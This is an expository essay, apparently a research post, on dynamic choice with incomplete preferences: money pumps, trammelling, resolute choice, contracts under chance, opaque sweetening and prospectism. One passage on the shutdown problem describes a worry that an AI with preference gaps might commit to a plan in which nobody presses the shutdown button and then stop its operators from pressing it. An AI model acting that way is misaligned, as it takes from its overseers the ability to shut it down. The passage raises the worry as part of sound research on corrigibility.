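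- A sophisticated agent works backwards from the last choice, predicting what it will do there. When it can't predict its choice because of a tie or a gap, it splits the problem into separate versions, one for each possible choice, solves each version, and picks the solution it likes best. Petersen shows that Strong Maximality doesn't guarantee opportunism for this agent, because working backwards compares options only locally. Dynamic Strong Maximality does.
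- A resolute agent picks a plan at the start and carries it out even if it later comes to a point where it would prefer to do something else. Petersen gives no formal derivation for this case, since such an agent by construction never carries out a plan that it considered inferior at the start.

He also proves versions of the results for naive and sophisticated agents that cover chance events. They guarantee that the agent doesn't end up with a plan it strictly disprefers to another available one, so when chance is involved, which plans they rule out depends heavily on how the agent ranks plans.

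The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice in 1990 as an alternative to expected utility theory. The usual worry is whether anybody can do it, since someone who plans in the morning to skip dessert may badly want it by evening. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* calls the psychological feasibility of resolute choice a fundamental problem. It treats a person as a series of selves who cooperate by ruling out certain decisions or by following their predecessors' recommendations, at least up to a point.

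The fruit agent has no such struggle when it holds B and refuses A-, since it never wanted A- more than B. Gustafsson argues against resolute choice in a chapter of his book. But even if it's irrational to stick to a plan that has become unattractive, it doesn't follow that it's irrational to stick to a plan when the agent has no reason to depart from it.

The PhilPeople abstract of Petersen's later journal article, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, begins with two popular views that may conflict even in everyday decisions where nobody's preferences change. The first is Aumann's claim that completeness is not a compelling demand on preferences, and the second is that a rational person's choices should be consistent over time.

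### Does the plan fill the gaps?

Critics of these repairs say that an agent which follows a plan ends up acting as if it had no gaps. The name for this is trammelling. The fruit agent's two promised trades show why one might worry. Three final bundles survive its comparison of plans, and each is also what an agent with complete preferences and a suitable exchange rate would choose:

| Final bundle | Best if an orange is worth |
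|---|---|
| (4,-2) | Half an apple or less |
| (2,2) | Between half an apple and two apples |
| (-2,4) | Two apples or more |

If the agent accepts the first trade and refuses the second, that is only weak evidence that it values an orange at no more than half an apple, because it could have picked any of the three bundles. Now suppose that the trader promises to come back tomorrow with the same two trades, and that the agent cares about its total stock after both days.

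If an agent gains (4,-2) today and (-2,4) tomorrow, counting apples first and oranges second, its total is (2,2). It would have preferred the (4,4) it could have had by accepting all four trades. So after taking (4,-2) today, it can't take (-2,4) tomorrow without following a dominated plan. It can still gain (4,-2) again, for a total of (8,-4), or (2,2), for a total of (6,0). Both fit an agent that values an orange at half an apple. No single exchange rate fits (4,-2) followed by (-2,4), because the first choice requires an orange to be worth at most half an apple and the second requires it to be worth at least two.

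When an agent knows of many offers at different rates, it has to choose roughly as if it had settled on one rate. This argument depends on the fruit from the offers adding up, so it wouldn't apply to choices whose results are unrelated. Where it does apply, the critics seem right to me about the agent's behaviour, though not necessarily about its preferences.

Petersen answers by distinguishing what an agent may choose, must choose and happens to choose. Trammelling, as he uses the word, would mean that repeated choices shrink the set of options the agent may choose. He illustrates the difference with a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anybody can predict that it will end up there. That doesn't show it preferred the hay, because it could just as well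 have set off towards the water.

On this view, the fruit agent makes a single decision covering both days. On the first morning, it picks one plan from all the acceptable ones. Taking (4,-2) on the first day and (-2,4) on the second was never an acceptable plan, so the agent doesn't lose an option overnight.

The small-improvement test still distinguishes gaps in the agent's preferences from ties. When offered A, A+ or B, the agent may take either A+ or B. In a separate game that also offers (5,-1), which is better than B, it may still take A+, and no complete ranking allows all of these choices.

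In a comment on Petersen's post, Wentworth objects that the proposal "just frontloads all the trammelling", because the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. He is concerned about the shutdown problem, which is how to design a capable AI system that willingly shuts down when somebody presses a button. Thornley has proposed giving such a system preferential gaps between being shut down at different times. Wentworth fears that a system with these gaps could settle on a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then actively stop its operators from pressing it, even though it could equally well have settled on a different plan.

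Petersen agrees that having several acceptable plans isn't enough to make a system safe to shut down, and says that other parts of Thornley's proposal have to provide that safety. The two are partly answering different questions. An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid sure losses and missed sure gains by following a plan. It takes a further argument to show that the gaps will affect what the agent does after it has picked a plan.

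Trammelling is harder to deny when offers come as a surprise. Suppose the trader offers B for A, the agent accepts, and the trader then unexpectedly offers A- for B. Petersen extends his rule to such cases by forbidding the agent to pick something if it knew earlier that it could have had something better. The agent could have kept A, which it prefers to A-, so it must now keep B, even though it has no preference between B and A-. It couldn't have planned this refusal at the start because it didn't expect the second offer.

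Petersen proves limits on how much this can restrict an agent's choices in sequences without chance events. If the sequence continues unexpectedly but offers only results the agent already knew about, the agent's choices stay as free as before. If new results appear, the agent can still choose freely among any that it can't rank against each other and that are not worse than any other result. He also shows that when options fall into classes, with each option comparable to every option in its own class and to none outside it, the agent stays free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes.

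The fruit agent's bundles don't sort into classes like that, because it can compare (0,0) with (4,0), and (4,0) with (4,-2), but not (0,0) with (4,-2). The number of classes therefore doesn't guarantee the agent any freedom, and how much it keeps depends on which bundles the trader offers.

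## What changes when chance decides which offer arrives?

When the trader promises both trades, the agent will be offered (-2,4) whether or not it accepts (4,-2), so at the first offer it can plan to accept both and reach (2,2). When a coin decides which trade is offered, the agent first chooses after the toss. If it is offered (4,-2), the coin landed heads and (-2,4) won't be offered. The agent can then end up only with (4,-2) or (0,0). It has a preferential gap between them, so it doesn't prefer any available plan to refusing.

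The expected bundle of (1,1) doesn't help now, because it was an average over two worlds and the agent has learned which one it is in.

In a sequence, the agent avoided the loss by remembering which plans it had ruled out, but that memory isn't enough here. Suppose the agent compares the four policies before the toss, rules out refusing both offers, and then sees the coin land heads. Refusing now is part of the policy it ruled out, but it is also part of accepting only on tails, which is still acceptable. If the coin had landed tails, the agent could have justified refusing as part of accepting only on heads. So it can refuse whichever way the coin lands, and its refusal will always be part of some acceptable policy.

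When trades come in sequence, the agent has already refused the first by the time it considers the second, and that refusal rules out a dominated combination of choices. When a coin toss decides which offer arrives, the agent never makes the other choice, so it has no earlier refusal to constrain it. To avoid a dominated policy, it has to settle on a specific policy before the toss and remember it afterwards.

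### When is there a remedy?

An agent can avoid a loss of this kind if it has a moment to think before the toss, knows the odds well enough, and prefers the gamble of accepting both trades to keeping what it has. It can't if its first chance to think comes after the toss, or if it has no reason to expect the offers and so can't decide in advance how to answer them.

How well it needs to know the odds is a matter of arithmetic. Let h be the chance of heads, and suppose the agent accepts with probability p on heads and q on tails. It then expects

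4hp − 2(1−h)q apples and 4(1−h)q − 2hp oranges.

The agent expects to gain both apples and oranges exactly when hp is more than half of (1−h)q and less than twice it, where h is the chance of heads and p and q are the agent's chances of accepting on heads and on tails. An agent that always accepts therefore expects to gain both only if the chance of heads is between one third and two thirds. With a coin that lands heads three times in four, it would expect to gain 2.5 apples and lose half an orange. If it instead accepts every offer on tails but only one in three on heads, it expects to gain half an apple and half an orange.

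If the agent isn't sure of the odds, one policy may still work for all the odds it considers possible. This requires the highest odds of heads to be less than four times the lowest. An agent that puts the chance of heads somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent can safely commit to one policy, but an agent that puts it anywhere between 10 and 90 per cent can't.

The remaining condition is that the person prefers the gamble. Mira, in Lederman's puzzle, has an earlier chance to commit herself and knows that the coin is fair, but Lederman thinks she may reasonably lack a preference for the Hard Game. If she does, she has no reason to commit herself to accepting, and she loses nothing by her own preferences when she refuses. Only people who would have preferred the gamble but never had a chance to commit to it have a real complaint.

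In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer could plan ahead for an agent that trades without foresight, or evolution could have the same effect.

Thornley points out that even a designer who knows the odds may be unable to stop an agent from missing improvements if the agent can't tell which situation it is in. Suppose the agent is equally likely to face either of two sequences. In one, keeping A means missing A+. In the other, taking B means missing B+. If the agent keeps A with probability p, its chance of missing an improvement is ½p + ½(1−p), which is one half whatever p is. If the first sequence comes up 60 per cent of the time, the designer can reduce this chance to 40 per cent by making the agent always take B, but no lower unless the agent can tell which sequence it faces. The fruit agent doesn't have this problem because the offer it receives shows how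 the coin landed.

### Agreeing before the offer comes

Wentworth used to think a market or committee could be safe from money pumps and still keep passing up gains forever. He credits Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, with changing his mind.

Their argument was about groups of traders. Suppose one trade takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms, and another gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, although the two together would leave Alice with two more peppers and Bob with what he started with. Soares replies that sensible traders would accept both, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, leaving each with one more pepper than they started with.

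Soares then supposes that Alice and Bob can't trade with each other and that only one offer will come. Either Alice gains a million dollars and Bob loses one dollar, or the reverse, and both know that the two offers are equally likely. He says they would agree to accept whichever offer arrives, since each then expects to gain $499,999.50. This has the same structure as the coin and the fruit. The agreement works because they can make it before either knows who will lose the dollar.

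Soares goes further and claims that agents who follow what he calls logical decision theory would take such bets. Roughly, such agents choose as if they were deciding what their way of reasoning does in every situation where it might operate. One of them could meet the trader for the first time after the toss, ask which policy it would have wanted beforehand, and follow that. This would work even if the agent had no chance to act before the toss, but its choice would then depend on an outcome that it knows did not happen. An agent that cares only about what it can still bring about would have no reason to choose that way.

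The ban on trading between Alice and Bob matters because, without it, whoever won the million could give the other person two dollars, and both would be better off in every world. The fruit committee couldn't do this even if trading were allowed. On heads, the apple-lover has four more apples to share, but the orange-lover doesn't want apples. A single agent with a gap in its preferences can't do it either, since it has nobody to compensate and no exchange rate for doing so. For the committee and the single agent, any gain from an agreement appears only in the averages.

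Wentworth replied to Soares that many real systems don't make deals like these. The pancreas and thalamus don't arrange side payments in energy, and participants in financial markets often coordinate badly. Soares accepts this as a description of real systems, and agrees that many are even worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps.

### John and David's pizza

Wentworth and Lorell put the argument into their pizza model, in which the two people with vetoes are called John and David. Both like cheese least and sausage best. They value the other three toppings as follows:

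| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

The offers come at random. John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but if they have mushroom and the next offer is anchovy, John refuses. If they have anchovy and the next offer is pepperoni, David refuses.

John and David sign a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto over switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his veto over switching from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now has a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

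There is no coin in their model, but a smaller game of our own shows how the contract works when only one of the two offers will come. If a fair coin lands heads, John and David are holding mushroom and can swap it for anchovy. If it lands tails, they are holding anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. Accepting whichever offer comes changes their positions like this:

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
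|---|---|---|---|
| John | −1 | +2 | +0.5 |
| David | +2 | −1 | +0.5 |

Each expects to gain half a unit, but neither world makes both of them better off. If they had kept their vetoes, they would have had an even chance of mushroom or anchovy. Under the contract, they have an even chance of anchovy or pepperoni. The chance of anchovy is the same, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they don't need to agree about how good or bad anchovy is.

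This makes the pizza contract easier to defend than accepting both fruit trades. Unlike the fruit gamble, the contract improves the chances of getting something that both people prefer, although the better pizza and the one it replaces occur in different possible worlds.

The split is even only if the coin is fair. If heads comes up three times in four, John expects ¾·(−1) + ¼·2 = −0.25, so he won't sign, though David expects 1.25 and would gladly do so.

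Wentworth and Lorell solve this problem by making the contract random. When John and David sign, a draw decides whether each is bound. With the unfair coin, David is always bound, and John is bound with probability one third. They then swap mushroom for anchovy with probability ¾·⅓ = ¼, and anchovy for pepperoni with probability ¼. The chance of anchovy therefore stays at one quarter, while a quarter of the total probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni. Each now expects to gain a quarter of a unit.

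John and David both gain if the chance of binding John is anywhere between one sixth and two thirds, not only at one third. John wants it close to one sixth, where his expected gain is almost 0.375 and David's is almost zero, while David wants it close to two thirds, where his expected gain is almost 0.75 and John's is almost zero. They may therefore fail to agree on a contract, even though they agree that some contract is better than none.

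Wentworth and Lorell recognise this as a bargaining problem and accept that a breakdown could leave the pair with a dominated arrangement. Soares says that the utility functions alone can't settle it, because doubling all of John's utilities doesn't change what he prefers. The pair also need a shared idea of what is fair. A commenter adds that contracts can be expensive, and cites the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which gives conditions under which people with private information about what a deal is worth to them will sometimes miss deals that would have benefited both.

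A single agent with a gap in its preferences faces the same range of acceptable policies, but it can pick one without bargaining because it doesn't prefer any of them to the others.

### Who wants to break the agreement?

As with the fruit committee, either John or David will want his veto back once the fair coin has landed. Using it would make John one unit better off on heads and David one unit better off on tails. So even though both welcomed the agreement beforehand, it needs someone to enforce it or a fine of more than one unit for backing out.

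If the contract is random, the problem arises before the coin toss. With the unfair coin, the draw leaves John free two times out of three. When that happens, David is still bound and expects to lose a quarter of a unit. So the contract has to bind them both from the moment they sign, before the draw and the coin toss.

A single agent with a gap has no such regret. If the fruit agent commits to accepting whichever trade it is offered, it can keep that commitment without acting against a preference, just as it could when it followed a plan through a sequence of offers.

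But the agent's preferences don't give it a reason to keep its word either. A small penalty wouldn't change this. Suppose the agent leaves a tenth of each fruit with a friend, who keeps the deposit if the agent refuses the trade. Refusing would leave it with (-0.1,-0.1), and it has a gap between that and (4,-2).

The deposit has to be two apples and two oranges before the agent strictly prefers to accept whichever way the coin lands, because refusing then leads to (-2,-2). John is much easier to hold to a contract with a fine because he knows exactly what would change his mind, which the fruit agent often doesn't.

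### When they disagree about the odds

These calculations all assume John and David have the same beliefs about the coin. Wentworth and Lorell say their argument relies on shared beliefs about which offers will come, and that without shared beliefs there may be no random contract that both sides like.

The coin game shows how this can happen. Suppose John thinks heads has a chance of three quarters and David thinks it has a chance of one quarter. Each thinks the outcome in which he loses is more likely, so each expects to lose a quarter of a unit if they accept whichever offer comes. Randomising doesn't help, because for either man to gain, the other's chance of being bound must be more than one and a half times his own, which can't be true for both.

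If their beliefs are swapped, so that John thinks heads has a chance of one quarter and David thinks it has a chance of three quarters, each expects to gain 1.25 units. That is more than twice what they would expect if they agreed that the coin was fair. They expect more because each is confident that the other will lose, not because the pizzas have improved.

In *No-Betting Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2012) argue that unanimous gains of this sort deserve less weight. When two people trade a banana for a mango because their tastes differ, neither can be wrong about what they like. But suppose Ann and Bob have a dollar each and disagree about whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the chance is two thirds, and Bob thinks it is one third. Each is happy to bet the dollar and expects to come away with about $1.33. At least one of them is wrong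 about the probability, and the bet doesn't add to the two dollars they have between them.

Suppose two gentlemen are about to fight a duel. Each believes he has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and each would leave town if he thought his chance of dying was above 20 per cent. Both therefore prefer to fight. But one of them will die, so if they shared any single belief about the outcome, at least one would want to call the duel off. The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity".

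Gilboa and colleagues therefore add a test. Everyone involved must prefer the exchange given their actual beliefs, and there must also be a single set of probabilities, which nobody has to actually hold, under which they would all prefer it. A deal between a founder who gives her company a 90 per cent chance of success and an investor who gives it 10 per cent passes the test, because the investor would be even keener if he shared her optimism.

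The pizza contract also passes because, whatever John and David actually believe, both would gain if they thought the coin was fair. When both want to sign, their disagreement may inflate the benefit they expect, but the contract doesn't depend on that disagreement.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might rescue an agreement when beliefs differ, and the same test helps to distinguish bets from insurance. In the earlier case, John and David each think the world where they lose is more likely. If a dollar is worth one unit to each of them, and David pays John $1.50 on heads while John pays David $1.50 on tails, each ends up half a unit ahead in both worlds, so their beliefs no longer matter.

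Both parties would like to raise the payment to $3, since each would then expect to gain 1.25 units. But the extra $1.50 only moves money from one to the other, depending on the coin. They could not both want the increase if they held the same belief, so it is a bet on top of the insurance.

This problem doesn't arise for the fruit agent. It has two ways of valuing a bundle but only one estimate of the coin's odds, so when accepting is better on both valuations, neither result depends on a mistake about the odds. The comparison between an agent with incomplete preferences and a committee is weaker when the committee members also disagree about the facts.

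### An improvement on offer only half the time

Chance can also decide which offers arrive after the first choice. In the sweetening pump, the agent gives up A for B because it knows it can then get A+. Wentworth objected to Thornley's defence of incomplete preferences by arguing that an agent may think ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. For example, when John and David decide whether to swap mushroom for anchovy, they may not know whether anyone will later offer them pepperoni.

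Thornley replied that the agent can work with probabilities. Suppose it expects an offer of A+ half the time after it takes B, and would accept such an offer with probability p. Taking B is then a lottery with a p/2 chance of ending with A+ and a 1 − p/2 chance of ending with B. The agent compares this lottery with A and, if it prefers one, chooses that one. If it has a gap between them, Thornley says neither choice is a dominated strategy, because he counts a strategy as dominated only when the agent prefers the lottery that another strategy would give it.

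With fruit, A is (0,0), B is (4,-2) and A+ is (1,1). If the trader has a one-half chance of offering A+ and the agent is sure to accept it, taking B gives an expected bundle of (2.5,-0.5). This is more apples but fewer oranges than the agent has now, so it has a gap between taking B and staying put. If the chance of the offer were two thirds or more, the agent would have to take B, since it would then expect more apples and no fewer oranges.

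Thornley has a similar example about careers. A is a job as an accountant, scoring 0 for love and 10 for money. A+ is the same job with a money score of 11. B is a career as a musician, scoring 10 for love and 0 for money. The person is sure that love deserves between 40 and 60 per cent of the total weight, but has no more precise view. An even chance of A+ or B averages 5 for love and 5.5 for money. If love gets 40 per cent of the weight, this gamble scores 5.3 and A scores 6. If love gets 60 per cent, the gamble scores 5.2 and A scores 4, so the person has a gap between the gamble and A. Here the chance of A+ would have to reach about 77 per cent before the gamble was better than A at every weight in that range.

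A contract like John and David's doesn't solve this problem. It worked for them because they already had some chance of ending up with anchovy, and they could offset every extra anchovy in one world with one fewer in the other. An agent that starts with A and keeps it never ends up with B. If it tries for A+, it adds a chance of B that it can't offset, because half the time the trader doesn't come back.

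A commenter objected that keeping A is a dominated strategy. Trying for the improvement would give the agent A+ in one world and B in the other, and the agent prefers A+ to A but doesn't prefer A to B. He wrote that decisions at earlier points should follow from the agent's ranking of final outcomes, without a separate preference about lotteries. Thornley answered that an agent may care about the probabilities of those outcomes as well as the outcomes themselves.

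Their disagreement is easier to see next to the original coin game:

| | Would the alternative have brought a preferred result in some world? | Does the alternative have higher expected value by every standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing both trades after the toss | No | Yes |
| Keeping A when A+ is available half the time | Yes | No |

An agent that minds missing out in even one possible world will object to keeping A but not to refusing the trades. An agent that judges by average outcomes will accept keeping A and object to refusing the trades.

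### Why "never worse, sometimes better" goes in a circle

The commenter relied on a relation that Thornley calls statewise pseudodominance. Lottery X statewise pseudodominates lottery Y if, in every world, the agent either weakly prefers X's outcome to Y's or has a gap between them, and in at least one world the agent strictly prefers X's outcome. This relation is weaker than statewise dominance, which doesn't allow gaps. If an agent's preferences are complete, the two relations are the same.

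It sounds sensible to say that an agent should always prefer a lottery that pseudodominates another. But no agent with gaps like these can do so and keep its preferences transitive. Thornley showed this with a cycle of four lotteries, and a single coin toss is enough to build it out of fruit:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4,-2) | (4,-2) |
| 2 | (3,-3) | (1,1) |
| 3 | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| 4 | (-1,-1) | (5,-1) |

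- Lottery 1 pseudodominates lottery 2. It gives one more of each fruit on heads, and there is a gap on tails.
- Lottery 2 pseudodominates lottery 3. There is a gap on heads, and it gives one more of each fruit on tails.
- Lottery 3 pseudodominates lottery 4. It gives one more of each fruit on heads, and there is a gap on tails.
- Lottery 4 pseudodominates lottery 1. There is a gap on heads, and it gives one more of each fruit on tails.

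An agent that followed the principle would have to prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to 1. Heads and tails mean the same thing in all four rows of the table, so Thornley matched up the worlds the same way for each comparison, though the commenter suspected otherwise.

Lederman discusses a more cautious principle, which the philosopher Caspar Hare calls "recognition". It permits an agent to take either of two options if there is no world in which the agent prefers one option's outcome to the other's. The fruit agent may therefore refuse the trade after the toss. The principle does not apply to any of the four steps above, or to keeping A when A+ might come up, because each of these comparisons includes a world in which the agent has a strict preference.

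The four lotteries pose no problem for the fruit agent itself. With a fair coin, lottery 1 averages (4,-2), lottery 3 averages (0,0), and lotteries 2 and 4 both average (2,-1). The agent has a gap between each lottery and the next in the circle, and it is indifferent between 2 and 4.

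## Must an agent prefer better chances at the same prizes?

An agent that refuses both fruit trades can say that accepting them would have been better only on average, because accepting gives no better chance of reaching any particular level of outcome. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, raised a problem that takes this reply away. Let A and B be two prizes with a preferential gap between them, say a skiing holiday and a beach holiday, and suppose that adding a dollar to either one doesn't close the gap. A fair coin settles what each of two gambles pays:

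| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | A | B |
| Sweetened gamble | B + $1 | A + $1 |

Both gambles give an even chance of holiday A or holiday B, and the sweetened gamble adds a dollar to either one. If the coin lands heads, the sweetened gamble gives B plus a dollar and the other gives A. If it lands tails, the sweetened gamble gives A plus a dollar and the other gives B. The agent has a preferential gap between the two prizes in each case, so it doesn't prefer the sweetened gamble's prize however the coin lands.

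Philosophers call this opaque sweetening. In Hare's version, the prizes are in two closed boxes, and the agent knows which box has the dollar but not which has A. John and David's pizza contract has nearly the same form when the coin is fair.

We can restate the example with fruit by letting A be (0,0) and B be (4,-2), and replacing the dollar with a tenth of each fruit. The plain gamble then averages (2,-1), and the sweetened one averages (2.1,-0.9).

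The sweetened gamble stochastically dominates the plain one. Both gambles have a one-half chance of a prize at least as good as A, and a one-half chance of a prize at least as good as B. But the sweetened gamble has a one-half chance of a prize at least as good as A plus a dollar, while the plain gamble has no chance of one. Russell's repaired definition gives the same result, because each prize in the plain gamble can be paired with its own sweetened version. If rationality requires people to follow stochastic dominance, the agent must prefer the sweetened gamble.

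Francis and Gustafsson set this against Statewise Maximality, their version of the principle Hare calls recognition. If, in every state, an agent may rationally lack a preference for one gamble's outcome over another's, it may also lack a preference for the first gamble over the second. So the agent may leave the dollar. If preference gaps can be rational, the two principles cannot both be true.

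### Prospectism

Hare's own tentative answer is a rule he calls prospectism. An option is permissible if and only if some completion of the agent's preferences gives it the highest expected utility. To apply it, let u be the utility function of any completion. The sweetened gamble's expected utility exceeds the plain gamble's by

½[u(A + $1) − u(A)] + ½[u(B + $1) − u(B)].

Both brackets are positive because every completion keeps the agent's existing preference for an extra dollar. This holds even if a completion assigns skiing a hundred times the value of the beach, since each holiday appears once in each gamble. No completion ranks the plain gamble first, so prospectism forbids choosing it.

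Doody points out in *Hard Choices Made Harder* that economists who represent an agent by a set of utility functions must accept the same verdict, so the fruit agent must accept it too. Anyone who thinks the agent may leave the dollar has to give up the multi-utility representation for lotteries, but can keep it for sure outcomes.

Hare also developed deferentialism, a rival to prospectism. Roughly, it lets the agent judge each world by a different completion, while prospectism requires the same completion for every world. In the fruit version, the agent could value an orange at three apples when judging heads and at one apple when judging tails. On heads, the plain gamble's (0,0) is then worth 0 and the sweetened gamble's (4.1,-1.9) is worth −1.6. On tails, the plain gamble's (4,-2) is worth 2 and the sweetened gamble's (0.1,0.1) is worth 0.2. The plain gamble is therefore worth more in both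 cases.

When chance plays no part, prospectism is permissive. An agent offered A, B, or A plus a dollar may take either B or A plus a dollar. *Ensemble Prospectism* (Kaivanto 2016) discusses an objection to this by Peterson (not the Petersen of *Dynamic Strong Maximality*). Prospectism leaves the agent open to the souring pump, because each swap is permitted by some completion, although no single completion permits them all. As before, an agent that remembered which plans it had ruled out would avoid the pump.

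Kaivanto's own remedy is a vote among completions. Three strict rankings of the prizes fit the agent's preferences, and A plus a dollar comes first in two of them, so the agent should take it. But this makes one dollar decide between the holidays, and an agent with this kind of gap denies that a dollar does so.

### The case for leaving the dollar

Suppose the agent could look into the boxes first. It would find either A in one and B plus a dollar in the other, or B in one and A plus a dollar in the other. It knows before looking that it wouldn't prefer the box with the dollar in either case. Why should it be required to have a preference that it would lose once it learned what was in the boxes?

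Francis and Gustafsson call this the Argument from Full Information and divide it into two premises. The first is that if one gamble is statewise maximal with respect to another, the agent can be certain that it would not prefer the other if fully informed. The second is that if the agent can be certain of this, it is permitted not to prefer the other now. The first premise holds as long as becoming fully informed doesn't change what the agent wants, so the dispute is about the second.

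A review of Hare's later book, *The Limits of Kindness*, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* shows how the thought applies to rescues. Someone may have no preference between saving one person in three hours and saving a different person in two and a half. By deferring to their better-informed self, they can still have no preference when they don't know who is in which place.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, gives a similar case about charity, though she writes about the value of outcomes rather than preferences. You are carrying cash for either a free-meals programme or a school arts programme. Neither cause is better, and they aren't exactly equal. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but you have forgotten which is which and can't check. You see a man walking east in the heat with a heavy suitcase, and you could give him a lift. Driving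 east has the higher expected value on any value function that assigns the lift some positive value, yet Schoenfield holds that you may drive west.

Her reason is a principle she calls LINK. If you are certain that one option will bring about more value than another, you must take it, and if you are certain that neither will, you are free to take either. Expected value is only a guide to getting things of value when we don't know what our acts will lead to. In the charity case, you know that driving east won't bring about a better result than driving west would. A theory that still requires you to drive east has, in her words, "an expected-value fetish". She compares such a theory to a doctor who recommends spinach over kale when everybody knows that neither is healthier.

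Schoenfield claims that ordinary expected utility theory respects LINK, and that any extension of it should too. Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* points to an exception. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave behind a second box, which holds a thousand. Taking both boxes gets you a thousand dollars more than taking only the closed one, whatever the closed one holds. But evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it is evidence for, recommends taking only the closed box. Doody thinks evidential decision theory is probably wrong. Still, it is a version of expected utility theory, so LINK reflects one conception of rational choice and doesn't follow from expected utility theory in general.

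Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, start from dominance instead. They consider a choice like this one:

| | State X | State Y |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | A + $1 | A + $1 |
| Option 2 | A | B |

It seems clear that you should take option 1, but ordinary dominance doesn't imply this, because there is a preferential gap between the outcomes in state Y. Bales and colleagues suggest that we are relying on a wider principle, that you should take an option if it is never worse and sometimes better. They call an option competitive if no alternative has a better outcome in any state. Under their principle of Competitiveness, every competitive option is permissible. Both gambles in opaque sweetening are competitive, so the agent may take either.

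The wider principle can't be right as it stands, because it produces a cycle among the four fruit lotteries. Competitiveness avoids this problem because it only gives permission, but it then needs a justification that doesn't rely on the wider principle. Doody also doubts the analogy with ordinary dominance. If two options are each at least as good as the other in every state, they are equally good in every state, so there is no reason to choose one over the other. But there may still be a reason, such as an extra dollar, when all we know is that neither option is worse than the other in any state.

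### Does the dollar count as a reason?

Hare argues that an agent must prefer the better chances. The dollar gives you a reason to take the box it is in. You have no reason to take the other box instead, because anything you could say for it (it might contain A, it might contain B) is equally true of the box with the dollar. Doody imagines that somebody asks you afterwards to explain your choice. You could explain taking the dollar, but if you left it, you could say only that you didn't end up with anything worse, which would have been true either way.

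Bales and colleagues reply that reasons don't come apart so neatly. In their example, your house has burnt down and a charity offers you a voucher for either a suit shop or a casual clothes shop. A coin toss puts one voucher in each of two boxes. The charity adds a dollar to the right-hand box and, if the coin lands heads, a suit to both:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | Suit-shop voucher, suit, $1 | Casual voucher, $1 |
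| Left box | Casual voucher, suit | Suit-shop voucher |

You want a suit together with the casual voucher far more than any other outcome, because then you are dressed for every occasion. Only the left box can give you this, so you should take it. Yet if you compare the boxes item by item, they offer the same chance of each voucher and of the suit, and the right box has a dollar more.

The example shows that Hare can't list the contents of the boxes one at a time and count them up, but it doesn't count against prospectism. The left box has an even chance of your favourite result and the right box has none, so the boxes don't offer the same prizes, and stochastic dominance doesn't favour the dollar.

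Hare's other argument uses a single closed box that holds A or B, depending on a coin. You may take the box, or the box and a dollar. Obviously you should take the dollar. The chances of each prize are the same as with two boxes, so if only the prizes and their chances matter, you should take the dollar there as well. Bales and colleagues answer that the one-box case convinces us because the dollar makes you better off in every world. To show this, they change the odds so that A goes in the right-hand box, the one with the dollar, only if a die lands on six, and otherwise B goes there. With one box, you should still take the dollar whatever the odds. With two boxes, prospectism now permits you to leave it, because the left box has a five-in-six chance of A and some completions value A far above B.

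In the fruit version, with a tenth of each fruit as the sweetener, the sweetened gamble averages more of both fruits only when its chance of yielding (0,0) plus the sweetener is between 47.5 and 51.25 per cent. A prospectist can accept this, since the claim was only about matching chances. But it means that a small change in the odds can remove the obligation to take the dollar, so "a free dollar is a free dollar" is not a good defence of that obligation.

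### Should an agent defer to its better-informed self?

Bader sides with Hare, and in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) defends the use of stochastic dominance even where some outcomes are not comparable. Francis and Gustafsson agree, and go after the second premise of the full-information argument. We often should defer to our better-informed selves, as when we know that they will prefer one option. We can't simply copy every attitude we know they will have:

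| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar on heads | A + $1 | A |
| Sugar on tails | A | A + $1 |

You should be indifferent between these two gambles now, even though you know you won't be once you learn how the coin landed. Or suppose you can bet on heads, bet on tails, or not bet. You know that your informed self will prefer one of the two bets to not betting, but at poor odds you still shouldn't bet. So anyone who wants to defer to their informed self about the *absence* of a preference has to explain why that attitude is special, and Francis and Gustafsson don't find an explanation in the literature.

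Another defence of the second premise, close to Schoenfield's, is that rules for choosing gambles are meant to help us get outcomes we prefer, so they shouldn't forbid a gamble when we know that the alternative won't bring a preferred outcome. Francis and Gustafsson agree about the purpose of the rules and ask how exactly they should serve it. One way is to add up how much better or worse one gamble does than the other in each state, counting a state as neutral if there is a gap between its two outcomes. This leads to preference cycles, as the fruit lotteries did.

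Their own proposal is that whatever favours a gamble must come from something that favours its outcomes. They return to the would-be lawyer or poet, who now faces opaque sweetening:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened | Poet + $1 | Lawyer + $1 |

Poetry is more fulfilling, which favours the plain gamble on tails and the sweetened gamble on heads by the same amount. Law pays better, which favours the plain gamble on heads and the sweetened gamble on tails. If a lawyer earns $50,000 more than a poet, the plain gamble pays $49,999 more on heads and the sweetened gamble pays $50,001 more on tails. So of the things the person cares about in the outcomes themselves, fulfilment balances out and money favours the sweetened gamble.

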